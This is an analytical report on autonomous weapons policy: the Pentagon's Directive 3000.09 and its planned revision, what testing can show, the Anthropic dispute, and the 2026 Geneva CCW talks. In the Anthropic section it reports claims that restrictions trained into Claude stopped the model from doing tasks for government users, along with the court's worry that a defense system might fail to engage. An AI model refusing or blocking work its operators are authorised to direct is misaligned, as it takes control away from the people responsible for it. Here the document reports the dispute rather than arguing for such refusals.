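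A person could also approve one particular target while the link still works and let the aircraft finish that attack if the link then fails. *Stop Saying "AI"* lists this "last mile targeting" among the uses of AI in weapons. A person still chooses the target, and the approval could expire after two minutes. This method does not help the aircraft find new targets after it loses contact.

An air force could require the aircraft to receive a coded message every 30 minutes to keep its permission to fire. If the link were lost, the permission would expire without anyone having to send a recall. On the full valley mission, which has an expected rate of about 0.5 wrongful engagements per hour, the aircraft could add no more than about 0.25 on average after the last message. This arrangement would also weaken the Dutch councils' 2021 objection to weapons that nobody can stop.

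An enemy who discovered the interval could protect the launchers by jamming for 30 minutes. The air force could respond by extending the interval to four hours, but the aircraft could then complete the whole mission without hearing from anyone, and the expected number of wrongful engagements would be back to two.

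## The United States directive on autonomous weapons and its 2026 revision

In the United States, the people deciding whether an aircraft's permission to fire lasts 30 minutes or four hours would work under Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy rather than a law. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update by 3 September. No new text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to what the Pentagon requires.

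### Human judgment without a person in the loop

The directive's main rule is that a weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 American government paper, according to which the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Judgment here means that people take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. A commander who studied the valley, set the limits and sent the aircraft could meet the standard without seeing a single lorry. This makes the American rule similar to the "wider loop" that the Dutch councils defended in 2015.

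The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A system still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can stop it, so Patriot's automatic mode qualifies. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An aircraft ordered to destroy the four launchers in one field would therefore be semi-autonomous, while one ordered to destroy any launcher in the valley would be autonomous.

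By the same test, the collaborative jets are semi-autonomous as long as the pilot picks each track, because the directive lists timing a shot among the tasks software may do. They would become autonomous if the pilot named only an area and a type of aircraft. Under the Air Force's promise about CCA weapons, the jets remain semi-autonomous for now.

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 one claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may be true of current practice but not of the text, which contains a procedure for approving weapons with nobody in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the directive's requirement for human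 judgment does not mean a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 update, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Four kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

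- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised defences that protect crewed vehicles, ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, as Aegis and Patriot do
- supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include a jammer

The third exemption might cover an autonomous UCAV that fires back at a missile battery, since the aircraft would be protecting a deployed autonomous vehicle, namely itself. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, roughly equipment and not people, and the directive leaves open whether a fighter with a pilot inside counts. The exemption also requires a supervised weapon, which the directive defines as one *designed* so that operators can intervene. An air force could argue that an aircraft with a jammed link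 still meets that definition. This would be a poor reading, since supervised weapons presumably skip the review because a supervisor can step in.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The service must still test the weapon and design it for human judgment, but officials outside the programme no longer have to confirm that it has done so. The waiver removes this check in wartime, when a service is most likely to be in a hurry.

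### Taking the aircraft through the review

Suppose the Air Force wants to buy the aircraft that hunts launchers in the valley.

1. **Classification.** The Air Force works out whether it needs the senior review. The aircraft would choose its own targets from a general class and would attack, not defend, so no exemption applies. A working group of policy, legal, testing and military staff can advise on doubtful cases.

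2. **Review before formal development.** The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering examine the design with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer. They verify that the aircraft will finish its engagements within the area and time that commanders intend, or else stop or get further instructions. They also check how it accounts for people and objects that are not targets, how it resists tampering, and whether there are adequate test plans and a preliminary legal review. The Air Force would have to show what the aircraft does at the valley's edge, at 5 a.m., and when it finds a launcher beside a house.

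3. **Testing.** The tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Testers have to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly.

4. **Review before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials now look for results where they previously accepted plans: trained operators, a display they understand, a clear way to switch functions on and off, and a final legal review. They also verify that someone will monitor changes in the aircraft's surroundings, data and use.

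5. **Use and modification.** Commanders may use the aircraft only as approved. It needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different from those the officials approved.

The three officials' strategic oversight covers a type of aircraft and a type of mission. They would not know about a particular mission, such as four aircraft going to one valley on a Thursday night. Commanders would decide whether to send those aircraft, under their rules of engagement.

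The weakest word in the procedure is "substantially". Moving the aircraft from open country to a city should require another review. But Shield AI expects to update mission software overnight, and a small change to the program that recognises vehicles could alter what the aircraft attacks without anyone considering the change substantial. The directive does require retesting after changes to make sure that safety features still work. It also favours fast reprogramming, because engineers need to correct mistakes. Both are sensible, but a team that reprograms the aircraft every night will find it hard to retest it properly.

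Another gap is that "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so a prototype could select and shoot at targets on a range before the second review.

Outsiders rarely find out how well programmes follow such rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by GAO, the congressional watchdog, which questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, which the directive applies to weapons. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. The ten projects included surveillance and decision-making tools as well as weapons, and some were at an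 early stage, so the survey doesn't measure compliance with the senior review. It still casts doubt on whether the monitoring assumed in that review will happen.

### What testing can prove

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended and calls for reducing failures to "acceptable levels", but it gives no number for either. A simple calculation shows how much testing a numerical threshold would require.

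Let p be the chance that the software wrongly attacks an ordinary vehicle. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the reviewers will accept at most one wrongful attack per 10,000 ordinary vehicles, then n is 3 × 10,000, so testers must show the aircraft 30,000 ordinary vehicles without it wrongly attacking any. At 20 vehicles per flight, this takes 1,500 flights, whereas the X-62A made 21 flights in about ten months.

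One error raises the requirement to about 47,000 vehicles, and two errors raise it to about 63,000. Good software could also fail the original test by bad luck. If its true error rate were one in 30,000, a third of what the standard allows, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of passing 30,000 vehicles without an error. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a true error rate of about one in 285,000.

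Testers can run 30,000 encounters quickly in simulation, but the result then applies to simulated lorries. Even with real ones, combat breaks the assumptions behind the formula:

- **The sample may be wrong.** Suppose one vehicle in 100 is a water tanker that the software takes for a launcher, and the tests included no tankers. The real error rate is then at least one in 100, a hundred times the standard, despite a perfect test record.
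- **The trials may not be independent.** If testers use 100 pictures each of 300 lorries, and the software either recognises a particular lorry or doesn't, they have closer to 300 trials than 30,000. The bound is then about one in 100.
- **The software may change.** A clean record covers only the version that earned it, unless engineers can give a good reason why the old trials still count.
- **The enemy chooses some of the cases.** An average error rate means little once an opponent has discovered which decoy fools the aircraft, because the opponent will use that decoy again and again.

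Testing still catches bad software quickly. A program that wrongly attacks one vehicle in 100 has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 500 without an error. Engineers can also verify some functions by examining how they work. For the X-62A's safety monitor, for example, they had a mathematical proof as well as flight tests. The reviewers could therefore have fairly strong evidence that the aircraft will stay inside the valley, but much weaker evidence that it will attack only launchers once there.

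The Pentagon may soon have fewer people to do this work. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that this year's defence budget request would cut funding for the Pentagon's operational test office by two-thirds.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year afterwards, citing the rapid development of AI. The new version must ensure the adoption of AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities" and be consistent with the rest of the memorandum.

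The rest of the memorandum could support either looser or tighter rules. It orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and criticizes earlier administrations for slowing AI with bureaucracy. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. On a strict reading, an aircraft that flies on after losing its communications link would fail that requirement. The memorandum does not specify whether to keep the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment.

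Lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the order could lead to a major change in policy. Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first, and that his team had written the 2023 text to cope with new technology.

The Pentagon may have missed the September deadline, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it. By law, the Secretary of Defense must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, but that notice might not become public. Until a text is published, outsiders cannot know what the revision changes, so claims that the United States has dropped or confirmed its safeguards are premature.

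Two outside proposals would change the directive's definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. CSIS would count the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 text excludes systems that are not weapons, so headquarters software that only recommends targets may not need the review, even if the aircraft attacks whatever the software recommends.

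A small change in the directive's wording could matter more than a new principle. If a revision let a "specific target group" include a type of vehicle, an aircraft sent to attack any launcher it found in a valley would count as semi-autonomous. It would no longer need senior review, even though the aircraft and mission were unchanged.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Two months before the memorandum, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how American forces choose targets but did not announce it. The document is unclassified but not public, so the main account comes from Bloomberg News, whose reporters reviewed it. NDTV republished their article.

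According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans would go from being in the loop to being on the loop. The chapter also suggests that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

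The document also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide them, and an appendix warns that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

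The official's statement and the new chapter are compatible if the statement describes the present and the chapter describes a possible future. The chapter does not authorise any weapon, and an autonomous UCAV would still have to pass the senior review. But the chapter is good evidence of what military planners expect to need, and they wrote it before anyone ordered a revision of the directive. The Joint Staff called the update the product of several years' work, so the present administration's enthusiasm for AI can't fully explain it.

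### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was also in a dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over fully autonomous weapons. In July 2025 it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, for work such as intelligence analysis and planning. The Pentagon later asked to use the companies' models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

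On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then had the company designated a risk to the national security supply chain under two laws. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review that decision.

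Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but maintained that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power them. The company has commercial reasons to avoid being associated with a lethal mistake, though it says the designation that followed its refusal cost it billions of dollars in business.

The Pentagon's argument is about who controls a weapon in wartime. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Anthropic had trained some of its restrictions into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, welcomed the ruling, which he thought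 would keep private companies' opinions out of the chain of command. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, argued that Congress had written the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She did not think it covered an American company that openly built in safety restrictions.

The Pentagon fears that a weapon will not fire when it should, while Anthropic is worried about unintended engagements. The directive's concept of failure covers both, but its safety rules concentrate on unintended engagements. The Pentagon has the better argument that a government, not its supplier, should choose among lawful uses. That argument does not answer Anthropic's claim about reliability, which the appeals court did not have to settle. The senior review would be the natural place to settle it, using test results. No such case is known, because the Pentagon is not publicly known to have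 put Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable military AI, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The rule on changes would be useful for an autonomous UCAV, since a commander who has set mission limits needs to know that the software has not changed since. But a supplier who doubted the software could only warn the government, not build in a refusal.

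### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services in a particular region or for a particular function. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the new command.

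Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the team plans to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach an initial capability by 1 October. The approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement Vincent quotes does not mention human judgment or testing.

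Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon needs a new law to create the command. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command in law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. It adds that the Senate would have to confirm the command's four-star commander, and that special powers over budgets and purchasing may need new legislation. This second account is more convincing because it cites the statute and a precedent, the re-establishment of Space Command in 2019. Congress may not help in any case, as Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support for the command in the annual defence bill looked weak.

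The new commander would have the same duties under the 2023 directive as any other combatant commander, including the duty to use weapons only as approved. Testing is the greater concern, because a provision in the Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command with its own budget line and operational test authority. The same organisation could then be responsible for fielding uncrewed aircraft quickly and for running the tests that might reveal reasons not to field them.

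### What Congress can see and stop

The laws Congress has passed so far give it information but no control. The law for the 2024 financial year created the 30-day notice of changes to the directive. The 2025 law required an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires notice within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. It also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by renaming the policy. But in a war, an aircraft could fly dozens of missions under a waiver in those 30 days before any committee heard of it.

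In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked six questions about the coming revision. He worried that mistakes could kill American troops or civilians in allied countries. He warned that an adversary could deliberately cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, hoping that the host country would then close its bases or airspace to American forces. Average error rates from tests would do little to settle that fear. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. NOTUS reported that month that he had not yet received any.

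The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would go further than notices. It would ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch and prohibit attacks planned without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it leaves as vague as the directive does. A useful addition would be a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could provide some of the evidence that test ranges cannot.

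The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) is a bill that would put much of the directive into law. It would tighten the directive by requiring the first review before prototyping, making approvals expire after three years, and requiring personnel to "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons in use. But it would loosen other parts. The under secretary for research would conduct the reviews, consulting the Vice Chairman only before fielding, and the policy chief would lose the power to refuse approval. The exemption for supervised defences against sudden attacks would also no longer be limited to protecting people.

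An autonomous UCAV that had lost its link could not meet the monitoring rule, but the bill contains an exception for weapons without continuous supervision. The Secretary of Defense would have to complete a review, find the aircraft safer and more reliable for the job than supervised alternatives, and then notify the defence committees. Any one committee could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. For the valley mission, the obvious alternative is a remotely piloted aircraft like the Reaper. To compare the two, the Pentagon would need to know how often Reaper crews attack the wrong vehicle, a figure it has never published.

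## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments that want rules for every country's autonomous weapons have mostly pursued them in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 they agreed on a text, but it has no legal force. In November they gave themselves two more years to turn it into an instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

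### A convention that works by consensus

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it.

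The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. This veto also keeps military powers in the talks. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) took over in 2017. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one to work on the same document. They met formally for 30 days over three years, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations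 Growing* (2026), the last meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The official date of adoption is 4 September because In den Bosch had proposed stopping the clock.

### What the expert group agreed

The group based its report on a working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The December 2025 version defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator taking part in those tasks. A system still meets the definition if a person has set the target's parameters, so mission limits would not exclude an autonomous UCAV.

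The draft bans the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully. It also bans using one if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as humanitarian law requires. For all other autonomous weapons, states should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
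- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it shuts itself down
- test it realistically and train the people who use it

The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and never uses the word "meaningful". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records that In den Bosch asked delegations in 2025 whether people could exercise such control before the system selects a target. The listed measures suggest that they could, since people would set most of the limits before launch. None of the measures requires a person to approve each attack.

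According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said hours before the report's adoption that the text did not require "constant direct human control" and allowed a weapon to act on its own within mission parameters that a human had authorised. This is one government's interpretation, but it fits the wording well. Strategic-level oversight of an autonomous UCAV would be compatible with the text if the limits were tight enough.

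The final version is weaker than the drafts. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version keeps the definition, the need for human control and judgment, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch explained that he had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful systems because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language.

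On 4 September In den Bosch also read out how the group understood its definition. Whether a system counts depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. People who pick out a particular formation have chosen a "specific group of targets", but if they name only a class and the system chooses among its members, the system falls within the definition. The Pentagon's 2023 directive makes the same distinction, so revising it to let a type of vehicle count as a specific target group would depart from the Geneva reading.

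The capability test might also cover more aircraft than people expect. The American collaborative jets wait for a person's order before firing, but they would count as autonomous weapons if their software could already choose a target and fire without one. It is less clear whether they would count if engineers first had to write and install an update.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened on 16 November. Before it opened, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

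After talks that ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November, the parties settled for a weaker mandate. An expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the parties agreed on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss radio and television). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to A News.

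Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states had called for them on the basis of the draft. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the convention, or 55 per cent of its membership. By November about 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Reuters reporting in Khaama Press. They would probably have won if the decision had been made by majority vote.

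News accounts differ on who stopped the talks. The Swiss broadcaster named the United States and Russia as opponents, and Reuters added Israel. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week.

At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye, which those news accounts do not name as an opponent, said in its statement of 4 September that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

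The American delegate sounded much milder on 3 September. He thought the draft was a robust enough basis for further talks and mainly wanted it to state existing law correctly. He did not reject a treaty in that statement, although Reuters reported that Washington and Moscow both preferred national guidelines (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, The Straits Times). China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone and did not say whether the rules should be binding.

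All of these statements came before the conference, so they are good evidence of what governments wanted but not of who objected on the last night. Even if Russia had given way, another government might still have blocked a treaty, since at least one had publicly stated its own objection.

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, votes by majority, so opponents cannot veto a resolution there. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the committee that called for negotiating an instrument, according to a Red Cross committee (ICRC) statement quoted by A News. The previous year's resolution had received 156 votes, and Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign coalition, described it as "a modest approach". Such resolutions are not binding, and an "instrument" need not be a treaty, which may be why many more governments voted for the resolution than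 backed binding rules in Geneva.

### Reviews under Article 36

Many states already have a legal duty to examine new weapons. Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The protocol binds Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. The United States signed but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Türkiye have not joined. The Pentagon reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules, including Directive 3000.09. Türkiye stressed in its September statement that it would conduct reviews only according to its own obligations.

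An Article 36 review is a weak check on an autonomous UCAV for two reasons. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The review also concerns the weapon more than any particular mission. Lawyers might approve an aircraft because it could lawfully attack warships far from shipping lanes, and a commander could later send it to a town. To prevent that, the approval would need conditions, and someone would have to enforce them.

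Software updates make a single review even less useful. The December draft calls for another review when a modification has a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. In September, In den Bosch replaced words like "substantially", which he considered ambiguous, with "material". The new word leaves as much doubt about whether an overnight update needs another review as "substantially" does in the Pentagon's directive.

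### Which aircraft would pass

The ICRC wants stricter rules than the expert group adopted. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the second would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

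The second rule would exclude objects that are lawful targets only because of their current use or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians. If an aircraft attacks the bus after it has gone back to civilian use, it attacks a civilian object. A missile launcher does not change in this way, although the opposing side may still capture it.

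The table applies both positions to five versions of an autonomous UCAV. The judgements about the expert group's text rely on the December 2025 draft and the changes that officials and campaigners described in September.

| Aircraft and orders | Expert group's text | ICRC's position |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks four launchers that a commander has picked out in one field | Outside the definition, if the aircraft cannot choose targets itself | Passes |
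| Hunts launchers in one valley for four hours, with few missiles and a measured error rate | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Attacks any civilian lorry that is carrying ammunition | Open: depends on how reliably it can tell | Fails, because only the lorry's use makes it a target |
| Attacks people who appear to be armed | Open: no specific ban, but it must spare civilians and anyone surrendering | Fails |
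| Roams a province for a day and adds new types of target by itself | Fails | Fails |

The valley mission is the hardest case because the wording leaves much about it unresolved. The commander can estimate and cap the number of wrongful engagements but cannot tell which vehicles the aircraft will hit, so a strict lawyer could argue that people have not anticipated the effects at all. The final text supports that argument less than the July draft did, because it no longer requires predictability and reliability.

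An aircraft that lost its link could still comply with the December draft, which accepts timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for the weapon to disable itself. An aircraft whose permission to fire expires at 5 a.m. would have such a mechanism even if jamming blocked every recall order. But the draft sets no time limit, so an air force could choose a limit of 30 minutes or four hours and claim that either complies.

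The ICRC's rule on targets would remove some of the hardest judgements, but the software could still misidentify targets. An order to attack only launchers satisfies the rule, even if the software then mistakes a water tanker for one. The rule probably works best for warships, which look much less like civilian objects than a launcher on a lorry does.

### Binding rules, and whether anyone could check them

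Supporters of a treaty want limits before armed forces come to depend on these weapons. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots warn of unlawful killings and a loss of accountability if sensors determine whom a weapon attacks. Austria told the September preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. The ICRC adds that weapons built to target people could spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists.

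Russia replies that humanitarian law already applies in full, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. Türkiye does not want the words "control" and "human judgment" to create new legal standards.

Russia is right that the law already applies, and the expert group's text repeats the point. But existing law sets no specific limits on the area or duration of a mission, and agreeing on those limits would be the main benefit of new rules. The claim about reducing harm is plausible for some missions, but nobody has published error rates that would support it.

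Verification is a more serious problem. Inspectors can count missiles and measure launchers, but two UCAVs that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval. An air force could show inspectors compliant software and replace it the next day. Türkiye has also said that the September text must not require states to share source code or training data.

Some checks would not require a state to reveal secrets. A state could give inspectors a cryptographic hash of its approved software, a short number computed from the whole program. Any change to the program would almost certainly change the number. Inspectors could later compute the hash of the software on an aircraft and confirm that it was the approved version without reading the code. They would still have to trust the equipment that read the software, and a matching hash would not show how the software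 behaves. The method also works only on aircraft that inspectors can reach, and a country at war is unlikely to admit them.

Violations of a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to detect, because a lorry destroyed by a missile looks the same whether a person or a program approved the shot. A government that obeyed the ban could therefore face an enemy who was secretly breaking it. States have largely respected the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers even though it has no inspections, but soldiers with burned retinas would be evidence of a violation.

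Outsiders could check compliance with some rules much more easily than with others. They could often detect attacks on forbidden targets or outside permitted areas, for example by photographing a destroyed bus or finding wreckage beyond an agreed zone. To learn whether a person approved a strike, or whether the aircraft's permission had expired, they would need the aircraft's internal records, which the government that launched it would normally hold.
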